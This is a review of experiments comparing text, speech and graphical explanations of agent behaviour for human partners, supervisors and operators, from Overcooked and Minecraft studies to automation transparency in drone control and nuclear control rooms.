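Ten computer science graduate students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning used PolicyExplainer and a text interface to view explanations of a simulated taxi that picks up and drops off passengers. All ten preferred PolicyExplainer's graphics, which they also rated as easier to understand and better for trust (p < 0.005 for both). With PolicyExplainer, they took an average of 40 to 59 seconds to feel that they understood an explanation. The text often took longer, and several people gave up on it, including one who said the explanations "were hard and made no sense".

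This is strong evidence against the text interface that was tested, but only weak evidence against text in general. The interface listed every condition under which the agent would take an action, in long run-on sentences, while PolicyExplainer drew one set of conditions or the three most common. A fair comparison would have put into words only the conditions that PolicyExplainer drew.

PolicyExplainer also had panels that the text interface lacked. They showed the value of each action, a picture of the situation, the agent's route and its current subgoal, and participants could use all of them to interpret an explanation. All ten participants said the pictures, route and subgoal were particularly helpful. Mishra and colleagues measured how well people felt they understood the explanations but did not test their actual understanding.

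In the last part of the experiment, which came closer to supervision, participants imagined supervising agents at a company and had to report anything unexpected. One agent was a warehouse robot that could carry two boxes but always delivered the first before picking up the second. The participants said that PolicyExplainer helped them understand this odd behaviour, but nobody tried the same task with the text interface. A sentence such as "The robot picks up a box only when it is not already carrying one" might have been enough to explain it.

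### Images, video and words for a robot's partner

Pandya, Zhao and colleagues (2023) combined pictures and text in *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration* because people in their pilot studies had asked for some text. Their participants worked as the robot's partners rather than supervising it, but they also needed to know what it was going to do.

In one game, a person and a robot each had to fetch a jewel from behind a door, which stayed open only while the other player stood on a button. Several plans would work, as long as both players followed the same one. To explain a plan, the program identified landmarks, which are moments that occur in every successful run of the plan. The first landmark might be the person stepping on the upper button while the robot takes the upper jewel. ChatGPT then described what happened between each landmark and the next in fewer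 than 15 words.

The researchers recruited 49 people and analysed data from 43. Before the game, participants saw still images of the landmarks with text, a video that paused for ten seconds at each landmark to show the text, a plain video, or nothing. Both groups that saw text finished their first game significantly faster than the group that saw nothing (p < 0.01 for each), but the plain-video group did not. People also followed the robot's suggested plan more often after seeing the images with text than after seeing the plain video (p < 0.01).

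The experiment cannot separate the effect of the text from that of the images, because nobody saw the text alone. The closest test is the comparison between the plain video and the paused one, which both showed the same recording. But the pauses also gave people more time to think and pointed out the important moments, and the two groups did not differ significantly. Each group had only 8 to 14 people.

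The advantage also depended on the task. In a second game, people and robots only had to reach their goals without colliding. People played their first game faster with any of the three explanations than with none, and the form of explanation did not significantly affect whether they followed the suggested plan (p = 0.94). When the robot's plan is simple, a plain video may be enough.

### A language model's summary against a highlight video

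These experiments date from 2018 to 2023, when text about a learned policy was often just a list of conditions. Language models can now turn a record of the agent's behaviour into a readable summary, which allows a fairer comparison between text and visuals. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) compared such summaries with videos made by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV.

The agents had to find a key and unlock a door in a small grid. A program turned everything an agent observed and did in 50 games into sentences, and GPT-4 Turbo summarised them. According to GPT-4 Turbo, one agent that could see only the squares near it kept to the right-hand wall until it met an obstacle.

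Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning checked summaries of six agents against videos. They agreed with 82 percent of the points, counting partial matches as half. All the reviewers of one summary rejected its claim that the agent often checked for walls in adjacent squares.

In the main experiment, 192 people watched a two-minute video of an agent and then rated both kinds of summary. Of these, 75.5 percent thought the text was better for understanding the agent's behaviour. Each person then saw three summaries, all text or all video, and matched them to three short clips of different agents. Accuracy did not differ significantly between text and video for any of the three agents, but with the short-sighted agent, people who had read the text were more confident than those who had watched the video (p < 0.001).

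The two summaries differed in content. The text could include facts such as the typical number of steps to the door, which a few video excerpts cannot show. But matching a video to a video should be easier than matching a text to a video, so the text may have conveyed more than the equal scores suggest. Neither task tested whether people could predict the agent's next action.

Several participants liked the text because it gave reasons. One had been puzzled by the agent's turns in the video and wrote that the summary "explains why". But the language model was given only a log of the agent's observations, actions and rewards, not the values behind the actions, so it inferred the reasons from the agent's behaviour.

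Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, made such inferences more reliable by training a decision tree to imitate the agent and giving the language model the path through the tree that led to the action. In one test, a rescue agent was exploring rooms before clearing any rubble, but its next move could have served either aim. GPT-4 identified the strategy in 18 of 20 such cases when given the path, and in none when given a sample of the agent's observations and actions instead.

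People who read the path-based explanations predicted the agent's actions more accurately than people who read other versions. They found the explanations as helpful as those by a human expert, but struggled to recognise invented facts. The experiment compared only texts, so it doesn't show how well a drawing of the same path would have worked. That comparison would be easy to run, since the path is already a simple diagram.

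*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people prefer text to graphics regardless of their expertise, but that text can lead to over-reliance. It proposes using a program to extract rules from the written explanation and evaluate whether they are correct, so that the check does not depend on the reader. Designers could check a policy summary this way before the supervisor starts work, but an explanation written during the task would need to be checked before the supervisor had to act.

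## Text, speech and speed in cooperative games

When a person and an agent play a game together in real time, reading the agent's explanations takes time away from playing. The players in such experiments are the agent's partners and not quite its supervisors, because they cannot approve or override its actions.

### A phrase or a decision tree in Minecraft

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) had people work with an agent to build a house in Minecraft, a game in which players collect materials and build with blocks. The house has four levels and 89 parts. Only the person can build, while the agent gathers wood and stone, crafts tools and leaves its surplus in a shared chest. The person cannot send the agent messages but can see the agent's view of the game in a corner of the screen.

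The agent's policy consists of two small decision trees with four outcomes each. The first infers what the person is doing, such as chopping or building. The second uses that inference and other facts about the game to choose the agent's next action. The researchers wrote both trees by hand, and the second changes as the house progresses through five phases.

The agent explained itself either with a short phrase, such as "Chop Birch Wood", or by showing the whole tree with its current path highlighted. The phrase is the text at the end of that path, so the tree also showed the reasons and the alternatives. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of graphics from the effect of extra information, though designers do have to choose between a short message and a full policy.

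In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each kind of explanation and another ten with none. The game stopped every two minutes for questions about their situation awareness. Explanations did not significantly affect perception, probably because people could already see both players' views. The phrase improved comprehension (p < 0.05), and the tree improved it more than the phrase did (p < 0.05). Only the tree significantly improved projection compared with no explanation (p < 0.05).

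The choice of questions accounts for some of the tree's advantage. One question was whether the agent considers the amount of wood in the chest, and another was whether it could craft sticks under its current strategy. The tree shows the facts the agent considers and the actions open to it, but a person who has read only "Chop Birch Wood" has to guess.

In the second experiment, 30 people built the house with the agent three times, once with each explanation and once with none, in random order. All had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. They had first built the house alone, and their times fell into two clusters, so the researchers called the 13 slower builders novices and the 17 faster ones experts.

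Novices finished faster with the phrase than with the tree or with no explanation (p < 0.05 for each). Experts were slower with explanations than without them (p < 0.05). They were also slower when the display included the agent's guess about what they were doing as well as its choice of action (p < 0.05).

The tree gave spectators the best awareness but did not make anyone build faster. Builders had to look away from the house to read it, whereas spectators had nothing else to do. Paleja and colleagues think the experts could already anticipate a cooperative agent, so reading about it hindered them more than it helped. This is plausible, though scores on the workload questionnaire did not differ significantly. The tree's layout also changed in each phase, so builders had little time to get used to any one version.

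These results need a larger test, because the researchers divided people into novices and experts only after seeing their building times, and the p-value for the experts' slowdown is about 0.04. Players rated the same agent as more intelligent and a better teammate when it showed them the tree than when it gave no explanation, which is another reason not to judge an explanation by how much people like it.

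### How a choice becomes a message

The main test of speech took place in a simulated kitchen. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) turned the video game Overcooked into a test of how well people and agents work together. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it in a dish, which earns the team 20 points. Players easily get in each other's way in the cramped kitchens.

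*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) used this game to compare written and spoken explanations with identical wording. The agent has two layers, both learned by reinforcement learning. A "Manager" chooses one of 12 subtasks, such as picking up an onion or serving the soup, and a "Worker" makes the individual moves. Because the subtask determines the moves, a message that names the subtask is faithful when it appears.

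The Manager chooses again at every step of the game. At ten steps a second, that makes 800 choices in an 80-second round. In a pilot with eight students, a display of every choice was overwhelming, so the researchers let only four kinds of event trigger a message:

- **Blocking:** the person is in the agent's way or close to its path ("Excuse me, I want to…").
- **Critical path:** the agent chooses a subtask that the soup depends on, such as adding the last onion ("I'll…").
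- **Distance:** the agent has walked a set number of tiles since its last message ("I'm going to…").
- **Subtask change:** the Manager switches to something else ("Now I'll…").

The program completes the sentence with the name of the subtask. It waits at least six seconds between messages, which limits a round to about 14 messages.

The pause prevents chatter, but it also delays corrections. Suppose that ten seconds into a round the Manager selects fetching an onion as the subtask, and the agent announces this. A second later the player steps into the agent's path, and the Manager switches to fetching a dish. The program cannot announce the new subtask until second 16, so the player's latest information is wrong for five seconds. A written message stays on the screen for four seconds, so it would be out of date for three of them.

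A message can therefore faithfully describe the agent's current choice and still poorly predict what the agent will do next, which a player needs to know when deciding which way to walk around the counter.

### Scores with text and with speech

In the experiment, 38 participants each played four 80-second rounds in the same kitchen. A counter in the middle forces players to walk around each other or pass things across it. Fourteen people got no explanations, 14 got text in a dark bar at the bottom of the screen, and 10 heard the messages in a synthetic voice. The researchers expected speech to be less demanding because it leaves the eyes free, as Wickens's theory would also predict.

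| | No explanation | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 125.0 | 112.9 | 116.0 |
| Improvement per round | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Felt bond with the agent (1 to 7) | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

People who got explanations averaged 114 points, about half a soup less than those who got none (p = 0.136). The published means and standard deviations give a 95 percent interval for this difference from 25 points lower to 4 points higher with explanations, so explanations may have lowered the team's score by a whole soup or made no difference. People scored about the same with text and speech (p = 0.745), but the interval for that difference runs from 17 points lower to 23 points higher with speech.

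Fernandes and Sardinha calculated that their sample had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of explanations only if the effect was at least 0.86 standard deviations, or about 18 points. For text against speech, the difference had to be at least 1.12 standard deviations, or about 26 points. The experiment could therefore easily have missed a benefit of speech as large as one extra soup per round. Mental demand was also nearly the same with text and speech (3.1 and 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 7), but that comparison is similarly uncertain.

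People who heard the messages improved fastest, and the researchers suggest that explanations help players adapt to the agent. However, the difference in improvement between people with and without explanations was not significant (p = 0.087). Alternatively, the speech group may have improved fastest because the voice distracted them until they got used to it. If one fits a straight line to each group's scores, the speech group started at about 99 points and the group without explanations at about 118, and both finished a little above 130.

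The trend is also fragile. In a three-page version of the study, published at a conference in May 2026, Fernandes and Sardinha reported an improvement of 5.4 points per round without explanations and a p-value of 0.158 for the same comparison.

Most participants played video games often and rated their familiarity with games at 8.1 out of 10 on average. They may have resembled the Minecraft experts, who did better without explanations. The score may also depend too much on the agent, which can react faster than any person. In a later study, *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024), Paleja and other researchers made both Overcooked players move at the same time so that the agent's speed would not dominate the score. This measures cooperation better, but it probably also removes some of the time pressure that makes the form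 of an explanation matter.

### Broken promises or missed messages

The groups differed most clearly in how they rated their working bond with the agent. People who heard it speak gave lower ratings than those who read its messages (p = 0.017) or got no explanation (p < 0.001). The overall difference between the three groups (p = 0.003) is only just significant after a correction for the 13 scales the researchers tested.

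Fernandes and Sardinha think people hear a spoken intention as a promise. A voice saying "I'm going to serve the soup" makes the agent seem like a partner with a plan, but the Manager has no plan and may choose something else a tenth of a second later. One person in the speech group had expected to "become more synchronized" with the agent but felt that it got in the way more with every round. A silent agent raises no such expectations, and one person who played with one wrote, "I think we became friends."

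The same results could arise if people missed the text. Several people in the text group did not notice the messages until later rounds, and one, who spent the game looking at the middle of the screen, noticed them only in the last round. If many others missed them too, the text group was almost a second group without explanations, and its higher rating is weak evidence of how people react to written promises.

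The comparison would then be between speech and almost nothing, and anything unpleasant about the speech could have lowered the bond. The voice came from each participant's own browser, so its quality varied. Hearing a machine repeat "Excuse me" may be irritating even if it always does what it announces. Fernandes and Sardinha argue that mental intrusion cannot be the cause because workload was the same with text and speech. But the interval for mental demand extends more than a point in either direction, and a voice can annoy people even if it isn't mentally demanding.

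Players also tended to overlook messages in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), in which 68 people made burgers with a language-model agent in a kitchen based on Overcooked. They overlooked messages because sending and receiving them during play was a burden. They understood the agent more from its actions. Teams in which both the human and the agent could send messages performed worse than the others.

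The two accounts could both be true. One person who did read the text complained that the agent said "it was going to do A and then did B or C", so people can also notice in writing when an agent doesn't do what it announced. An experiment could separate the accounts by giving the same voice to two agents, one that follows its announced plans and one that often abandons them. It could also put the text next to the agent, where players are already looking.

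The bond result is less secure than its p-value suggests. The conference version covered the same 38 people but reported no significant effects on any of the subjective ratings, so the bond result must depend on how the researchers analysed the questionnaire. The speech group may also have lost more people than the others. The researchers recruited 41 people, and their assignment method should have produced groups of 13 or 14, so the three people they excluded were probably all in the speech group.

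A weaker bond with such an agent might even be appropriate for a supervisor. The person who noticed that the agent broke its written promises sensibly began to watch what it did instead of relying on what it announced. But a supervisor who has learned to ignore the agent's messages may also ignore an important one.

Fernandes and Sardinha recommend changing the policy so that the Manager commits to a subtask for longer than one step and takes the person's goals into account. Similarly, one participant suggested that the agent could tell a player to get out of the way instead of announcing that it was trying to serve a plate.

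Pandya and colleagues had already built a robot that stuck to its plan, though for a different reason. In their pilot study of the game with the jewels and doors, a learned policy completed one of the strategies with only a quarter of the participants. They replaced it with a planner that moves between the landmarks named in the explanation and changes strategy only if the person's first moves suggest a different one. This makes the explanation a good forecast of the robot's actions, but an agent that follows its stated plan too strictly would keep fetching onions for a pot that its partner has already filled.

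An easier remedy might be to improve the timing of the messages. The program could announce a subtask only after the Manager has kept choosing it for half a second, and could let a correction interrupt the six-second pause. The first change would delay every message slightly, and the second would bring back some of the frequent messages that the pause was meant to prevent.

### Drawing the agent's next moves

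In *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) display a forecast of the agent's next three moves on the kitchen floor, as a trail of arrows and icons that gradually change in size and transparency. If the agent is about to go right twice and then up, the player sees two arrows pointing right and one pointing up.

The forecast comes from a separate neural network, which learned to predict the agent's moves from recordings of it playing with other programs. During the game, this predictor uses the last ten steps to estimate the next three, without access to the agent's policy. It can therefore work with an agent that nobody can interpret, but it doesn't explain the agent's moves, so a player who sees an arrow towards the pot has to work out why the agent is going there.

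The experiment had 87 participants in three groups. One group saw the predictions, another saw random moves drawn in the same style, and the third saw no predictions. Everyone played ten 80-second games, with two different agents in each of five kitchens. The random moves were a control to test whether having something to look at was enough to improve play.

In four of the five kitchens, teams scored significantly higher with real predictions of the agent's next move than with none, while random predictions brought no improvement. In the fifth, the two players could divide the work so that they hardly ever crossed paths. The predictions did not help there, although about 80 percent of them were correct, because knowing the agent's next move is useful only if it might affect the player's own.

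People also rated themselves, on a scale from 1 to 7, as better able to predict the agent when they saw the real forecasts. This rating does not measure how accurate their predictions were. Wang and colleagues treated the games as independent even though each person played ten, so their p-values are probably too low.

Across the kitchens and agents, the predictor got between 60 and 87 percent of individual moves right. It was usually less accurate with people than in tests with other programs, probably because people play less predictably. It is more worrying for a supervisor that people who saw random predictions tended to rate them 3 or 4 out of 7 for satisfaction. Nobody had told them the arrows were random, and many seem not to have realised how bad the predictions were.

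The arrows avoid some of the problems with messages in Overcooked. They appear where the player is looking, and the program keeps updating them, so an abandoned plan does not stay on the screen for seconds. But they cover only a short time. Wang and colleagues ran the game at five steps a second, half the speed that Fernandes and Sardinha used, and even then three moves take 0.6 seconds. A message such as "I'm going to serve the soup" describes a trip of several seconds, though the agent may not complete it.

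None of these experiments compares graphics with text that has the same content while people play at full speed, so they do not establish that graphics work in Overcooked and words do not. The arrows and the messages conveyed different things about different agents, in different kitchens and at different speeds. Fernandes and Sardinha matched the content but compared text with speech, Paleja and colleagues compared text with a graphic that contained much more information, and Wang and colleagues did not test text.

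The missing experiment, a comparison of text with pictures, would not be hard to run in Overcooked. When a trigger occurs, one group could read "I'm going to pick up an onion" above the agent's head, and another could see a picture of an onion there. The text and the picture would each appear for four seconds, and the agent would behave the same way in both groups. There are only 12 subtasks, so players could learn the pictures in a few minutes.

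### Short and long text for a busy audience

When people have little attention to spare, the length of a text may matter as much as the choice between text and graphics. *Wait, But Why?* (Robertson, Kokkinakis and colleagues, 2021) starts from a puzzle about live commentary on video games. People learning about a system mostly ask why it does something, but an earlier study found that only 3 percent of commentators' remarks answered such questions, while most described what was happening.

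Robertson and colleagues showed 111 players of Dota 2, a battle game for two teams of five, the first ten minutes of a professional match. The match was between people, not agents, and the participants only watched. One group had only the video and its spoken commentary. The other two also had a map beside the video, on which icons appeared at 12 important events. Clicking an icon opened a text that summarised what had happened in about 22 words for one group and explained why in about 75 for the other.

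At Brysbaert's average reading speed, a summary takes five to six seconds to read and an explanation takes 19. Reading all 12 summaries would take just over a minute, but reading all 12 explanations would take almost four minutes of a ten-minute video that participants could not pause.

| | No text | What happened | Why it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about the match (of 7) | 3.78 | 5.03 | 4.64 |
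| Mental effort (1 to 9) | 5.10 | 5.65 | 6.20 |

Compared with people who saw no text, those who read the summaries remembered significantly more, and those who read the explanations reported significantly more effort. Robertson and colleagues conclude that explanations of why are too demanding during a live match. This is plausible but not established, because the two groups with text did not differ significantly from each other in memory or effort. The explanations were also more than three times as long as the summaries, so their length may have caused any difficulty, and a 22-word explanation of why might have worked as well as a summary.

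The questions also favoured the summaries. All seven asked which player had done something, such as scoring the first kill, and none asked why, so the explanations could have helped a viewer understand the match much better without raising their score. The comparison with the video-only group has another weakness, because the researchers excluded anyone with a map who had clicked fewer than half of the icons. This probably removed some of the least attentive people from the two groups with maps, but the same rule could not be applied to the video-only group, which had no icons to click.

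The map solved one problem that Overcooked players had with text. An icon stayed available for a minute, and its text stayed open until the viewer closed it, so people could wait for a quiet moment to read. This works for events that have already happened, but a message about what an agent is going to do may no longer be true by the time the player reads it.

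## Operators of unmanned vehicles and control rooms

People who operate drones, aircraft or power plants have to act on what their screens show, often while watching several machines at once. Researchers who design those screens usually write about *transparency*, by which they mean letting the operator see what the machine is doing, why, and what it will do next. This is a broader meaning than Verhagen's. Most of their experiments compare a display with a more detailed version of the same display, so they are better evidence about how much to tell an operator than about whether to use pictures or text.

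### Three levels of information

The dominant framework in this field is the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. Its three levels correspond to perception, comprehension and projection, the three parts of situation awareness. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments, eight of which based their displays on this model. They describe a screen on which icons and colours cover all three levels for a robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers. The right-hand column below puts an invented example of that screen into words:

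| Level | On the screen | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What the agent is doing | A battery indicator, and a numbered icon for a waypoint on the map | "Battery at 60 percent. Heading for waypoint 3." |
| 2. Why | A time indicator that marks the robot's priority | "Priority: saving time." |
| 3. What it expects, and how certain it is | A red box beside a clock icon for lost time, and a light red border around an event for uncertainty | "The obstacle ahead will probably cost time." |

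At Brysbaert's average reading speed, the 18 words take four to five seconds to read. An operator who knows the icons could probably take in the screen faster, but has to remember that a red box means lost time and a light red border means the robot is unsure, whereas the word "probably" can be understood without a legend. The two columns would make a good comparison of words and icons with the same content, but the experimenters varied how much of this information the screen showed and always used icons and colours.

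In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) examined the tests of the model and thought it was too early to call the model validated. Designers have put the same kind of information at different levels, sometimes within a single display. For instance, a line showing the robot's planned route could count as its goal (Level 1) or as a projection (Level 3). Performance and trust improved as the level increased in some experiments but not in others, and the few effects on situation awareness were weak.

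### Choosing a plan for several vehicles

Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested the model with people defending a military base using unmanned land, air and sea vehicles. An agent proposed plans based on the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities, and the person had to choose the best one. The simplest display gave only the basic plan, a fuller one added the agent's reasoning, and the fullest added its projections and uncertainty. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, the added information included text (text boxes and bullet points) and graphics (sprocket shapes, colours and icons of varying opacity).

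With more information, people accepted more of the correct proposals and rejected more of the incorrect ones. Their workload, measured with the NASA-TLX and eye tracking, did not differ significantly, and there was little sign of a change in response time. In a later experiment with a similar task, people also chose correctly more often, but they responded more slowly.

People seem to have used the information in the fuller display to judge the agent's plans. If the display had only made the agent more persuasive, they would have accepted more of its bad plans too. Because they got the text and the graphics together, the experiment cannot establish which of the two helped, or whether people needed both. Someone who spotted a bad plan might have read about the problem in a bullet point or noticed a faint icon.

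Extra information can save time. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports that people took an average of 13.5 seconds to reach a correct decision with a highly transparent display and 18.0 seconds with a moderately transparent one. They also rated their workload slightly lower with the more transparent display (53.0 against 57.6). *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports the same advantages, along with more accurate use of the advice. A likely reason is that a more transparent display spares operators some calculations, such as estimating a drone's arrival time from its distance and speed.

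In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, people had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice about which vehicle to send. A more transparent display helped them use the advice more accurately, but the shorter limit still made them less accurate and raised their workload. If these decisions were about as hard as the ones that took 13.5 seconds on average, 12 seconds would have been too short for many people even with the best display.

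Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that people who could choose how much information the automation gave them (its level of transparency) used it no more accurately than people with a fixed level.

### The pattern across 17 experiments

Van de Merwe and colleagues found that the benefit of transparency depended on the operator's job. People who responded to an agent's proposals generally judged them more accurately when they had more information, without an increase in workload. For people who supervised the automation and could step in, the results tended towards better awareness, lower workload and better performance. For people who only monitored it, the results were unclear, partly because few of those experiments measured performance. People who only monitor may lack a reason to look at the explanation because they have no specific decision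 to make.

Nine of the experiments measured situation awareness, with mixed results, perhaps partly because they measured it in different ways. In one experiment, transparency improved scores on the SAGAT test but not on the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), in which people rate their own awareness. The reviewers suspect that SART measures confidence more than awareness.

Only two experiments found an increase in workload, one with graphics and one with text. In the first, extra symbols on the squad robot's display made people's eyes rest on it for longer. In the second, Guznov and colleagues (2020) had people supervise a robot that described what it saw and did in messages such as "I see an obstacle on the right, so I am turning left." A fuller version added the purpose, "in order to avoid a collision". People reported more physical workload with the fuller messages, which the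 experimenters attributed to the extra reading. Neither awareness nor performance improved, perhaps because most people would guess that a robot turns away from an obstacle to avoid hitting it.

Other researchers drew a drone's past, present and projected flight path, and had the drone send messages such as "Please control my altitude and speed, I can follow my flight path." Operators' awareness improved and their workload fell. A line on a map is a natural way to show where the drone is going, while a sentence is better for telling the operator which controls to take over. The experiment supports giving operators both kinds of information, but it does not support choosing one form over the other.

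Twelve of the 17 experiments tested students or other non-experts instead of people who do these jobs, and the samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. Experts might need less explanation, as the Minecraft experts seemed to, or they might benefit more from a dense display.

### Automation in a nuclear control room

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, worked with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. In two of their three experiments, the automation controlled individual components through devices such as controllers and safety interlocks. The researchers displayed its activity next to the components on the screen and added verbal feedback and displays for detailed monitoring. With these changes, operators responded faster to problems in the plant, detected more deviations and found the task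 less complex.

In one of these experiments, operators received verbal feedback on what equipment had failed, verbal feedback on what had failed and why, or no verbal feedback. They rated their awareness highest when they were told the reason. Both kinds of feedback used words, so the improvement came from the diagnosis rather than the use of words. A marked-up diagram of the plant might have conveyed the diagnosis equally well. The result also relies on SART, in which operators rate their own awareness, so they may have become more confident rather than more aware.

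In the remaining experiment, an agent carried out a cold start-up of the whole plant, and the crew had to intervene if it was interrupted. Two extra displays showed the agent's current step, alerts, planned actions and history. Crews with these displays did not have better situation awareness, feel less workload or meet their goals more often. They also detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked less information.

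Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews struggled to monitor the plant and the agent at once, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. Wickens's theory would predict this conflict because both tasks required looking and reading. But the explanations had moved from the components to separate screens at the same time as the automation changed from local devices to a plant-wide agent, so either change could have caused the difficulty. Skraaning and Jamieson sensibly advise designers not to assume a display that works for simple automation will work for an agent.

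Hiding the automation can be far worse. Skraaning and colleagues discuss the Boeing 737 MAX, which had software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. In two fatal crashes, a faulty sensor triggered the software. The pilots had no display of what the software was doing, and their manual did not mention it. Boeing had considered a warning light for failures in this system, but later combined it with the warning for another system.

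Skraaning and colleagues do not conclude that operators should see everything. Electronic stability control in cars corrects skids silently and saves thousands of lives a year, and explaining each correction would probably only distract the driver. Silence is reasonable when the automation is reliable and the person never has to correct it, which Boeing wrongly assumed was true of its software.

### When the automation is wrong

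The largest synthesis is *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023). According to the summary in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (Stites, Matzen and colleagues, 2026), transparency improved speed, error rates, trust, effective reliance and situation awareness across 89 experiments, but could also lead to over-reliance when the system was wrong.

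Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, gives the effect sizes separately for routine work and for occasions when the automation fails. Such figures usually express a difference in standard deviations, and a negative number here means fewer errors:

| Effect of more transparency on | Routine work | Automation failure |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.72 | 1.12 |
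| Dependence on the automation | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Error rate | −1.02 | −0.44 |

Transparency raised dependence about four times as much during failures as in routine work, which is the opposite of what a supervisor needs. Errors still fell during failures, but less than half as much as in routine work. These results seem contradictory because accepting bad advice is itself an error, but the averages may come from partly different sets of experiments, and some experiments may also have counted other kinds of error. The figures therefore suggest that transparency protects people less when the automation fails, which is when they most need protection, but they do not establish that it leaves them worse off in those cases.

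Whether an explanation can reveal a failure depends on the cause. In Short's experiments, people used an automated snow forecast to decide whether to close a school, which they were supposed to do if at least 6 inches fell. The transparent version also showed the raw data behind the forecast. Suppose the forecast is 4 inches and 8 inches fall. If the data pointed to 8 inches, the program miscalculated, and a user could have caught the mistake by comparing the two figures. If the data also pointed to 4 inches, the weather was unpredictable, and nothing on the screen could have warned the user. The explanation may then do harm by making a wrong forecast look well supported.

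People also have to check the automation's answers themselves. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found that transparency did not make decisions more accurate and that people verified the automation less. A detailed explanation can apparently make people think someone has already checked the answer.

The average benefit is less certain than the large meta-analysis suggests. Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Pooling also combines very different designs, since "more transparency" can mean a line of text, a battery icon or a second screen.

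Designers could instead warn operators in advance about the automation's weaknesses. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that instructions about simple features of the algorithm substantially improved performance, whereas showing its confidence on each trial did not. But Stites and colleagues found that a written warning affected neither trust nor the brain's response to errors. They had 24 people watch a simulated algorithm identify letters and told half of them which letter it identified more accurately. When the gap was wide, with the algorithm right 80 percent of the time for one letter and 40 percent for the other, people trusted it more on its better letter with or without the warning.

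Stites and colleagues infer too much when they conclude that people cannot combine a written description of the algorithm's performance with what they see it do. Each group had only 12 people, who had no decision to make. They could also see every error for themselves, so the written warning told them little that they would not soon learn by watching. An operator whose agent fails rarely, or in ways that are hard to see, has more to gain from such a warning.

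### Describing the situation or recommending an action

A *descriptive* explanation gives the operator information for making a decision, while a *prescriptive* one guides them towards a particular choice. For example, a map could shade the areas where the robot predicts danger, or it could show an arrow along the route the robot recommends. Because both are graphics, comparing them tests the effect of the explanation's purpose and doesn't show whether graphics work better than words.

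*Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey, 2022) compared visual and textual explanations at each level of the transparency model. The 180 participants played an online game in which they shot down missiles to defend cities. About 30 percent of the missiles would have missed the cities anyway, and drifting clouds hid some missiles. In some sessions an agent did the aiming, but players could take over at any time. The agent chose the wrong target 20 percent of the time.

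Each group of 30 people saw one of six graphics. The researchers calculated an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of threatening missiles a player hit with the share of the player's hits that were on threatening missiles. The table gives the change in this score when people had the graphic but no aiming agent, compared with playing unaided:

| Level | Descriptive graphic | Change | Prescriptive graphic | Change |
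|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What | Numbers showing the agent's order of priority | +0.05 | Red triangles on threats, green polygons on harmless missiles | −0.04 |
| 2. Why | Lines showing where the missiles are heading | +0.04 | Red squares, larger and more opaque on more important targets | +0.04 |
| 3. What next | A graph of the team's performance and its trend | +0.01 | A path linking targets in the agent's planned order | −0.08 |

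Daronnat and colleagues conclude that Level 1 improved performance the most and that people did better with descriptive explanations. The scores do not support either conclusion well. The average change was 0.04 at Level 2 and 0.005 at Level 1, where one graphic helped and the other did not. The group with the triangles also scored about 0.83 unaided, while the other groups scored between 0.71 and 0.74. It therefore had less room to improve, and its lower score with the triangles may partly reflect an unusually good first session.

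The advantage of descriptive explanations depends on how the researchers labelled the graphics. They called the numbers descriptive, although these show players which missiles to shoot first, and the triangles prescriptive, although these only mark the threatening missiles. Swapping the two labels makes the average change about 0.003 for both types. At Level 2, where the labels are easier to defend, the two types do not differ in this score.

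At Level 2, the red squares helped people hit 7 percentage points more of the threatening missiles, compared with 3 for the lines. But the lines did more to help people avoid harmless missiles, raising the share of hits that were on real threats by 5 points, compared with 1 for the squares. The lines let players see where a missile will land and rule it out if it is harmless, whereas players who see a red square may simply shoot at it. An operator with plenty of ammunition might prefer the squares, but the lines would be better for one who must not hit the wrong target.

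The path showing the agent's plan did the most harm when people aimed for themselves, lowering the share of threatening missiles they hit by 9 percentage points. When the agent was aiming, however, people who saw this path took control less than those who saw the triangles, lines or squares, and they trusted the agent more than the triangle group did. Their reliance may have been justified, because people generally scored higher with the agent than without it. But a display that encourages people to leave the task to the agent may not prepare them to do it themselves.

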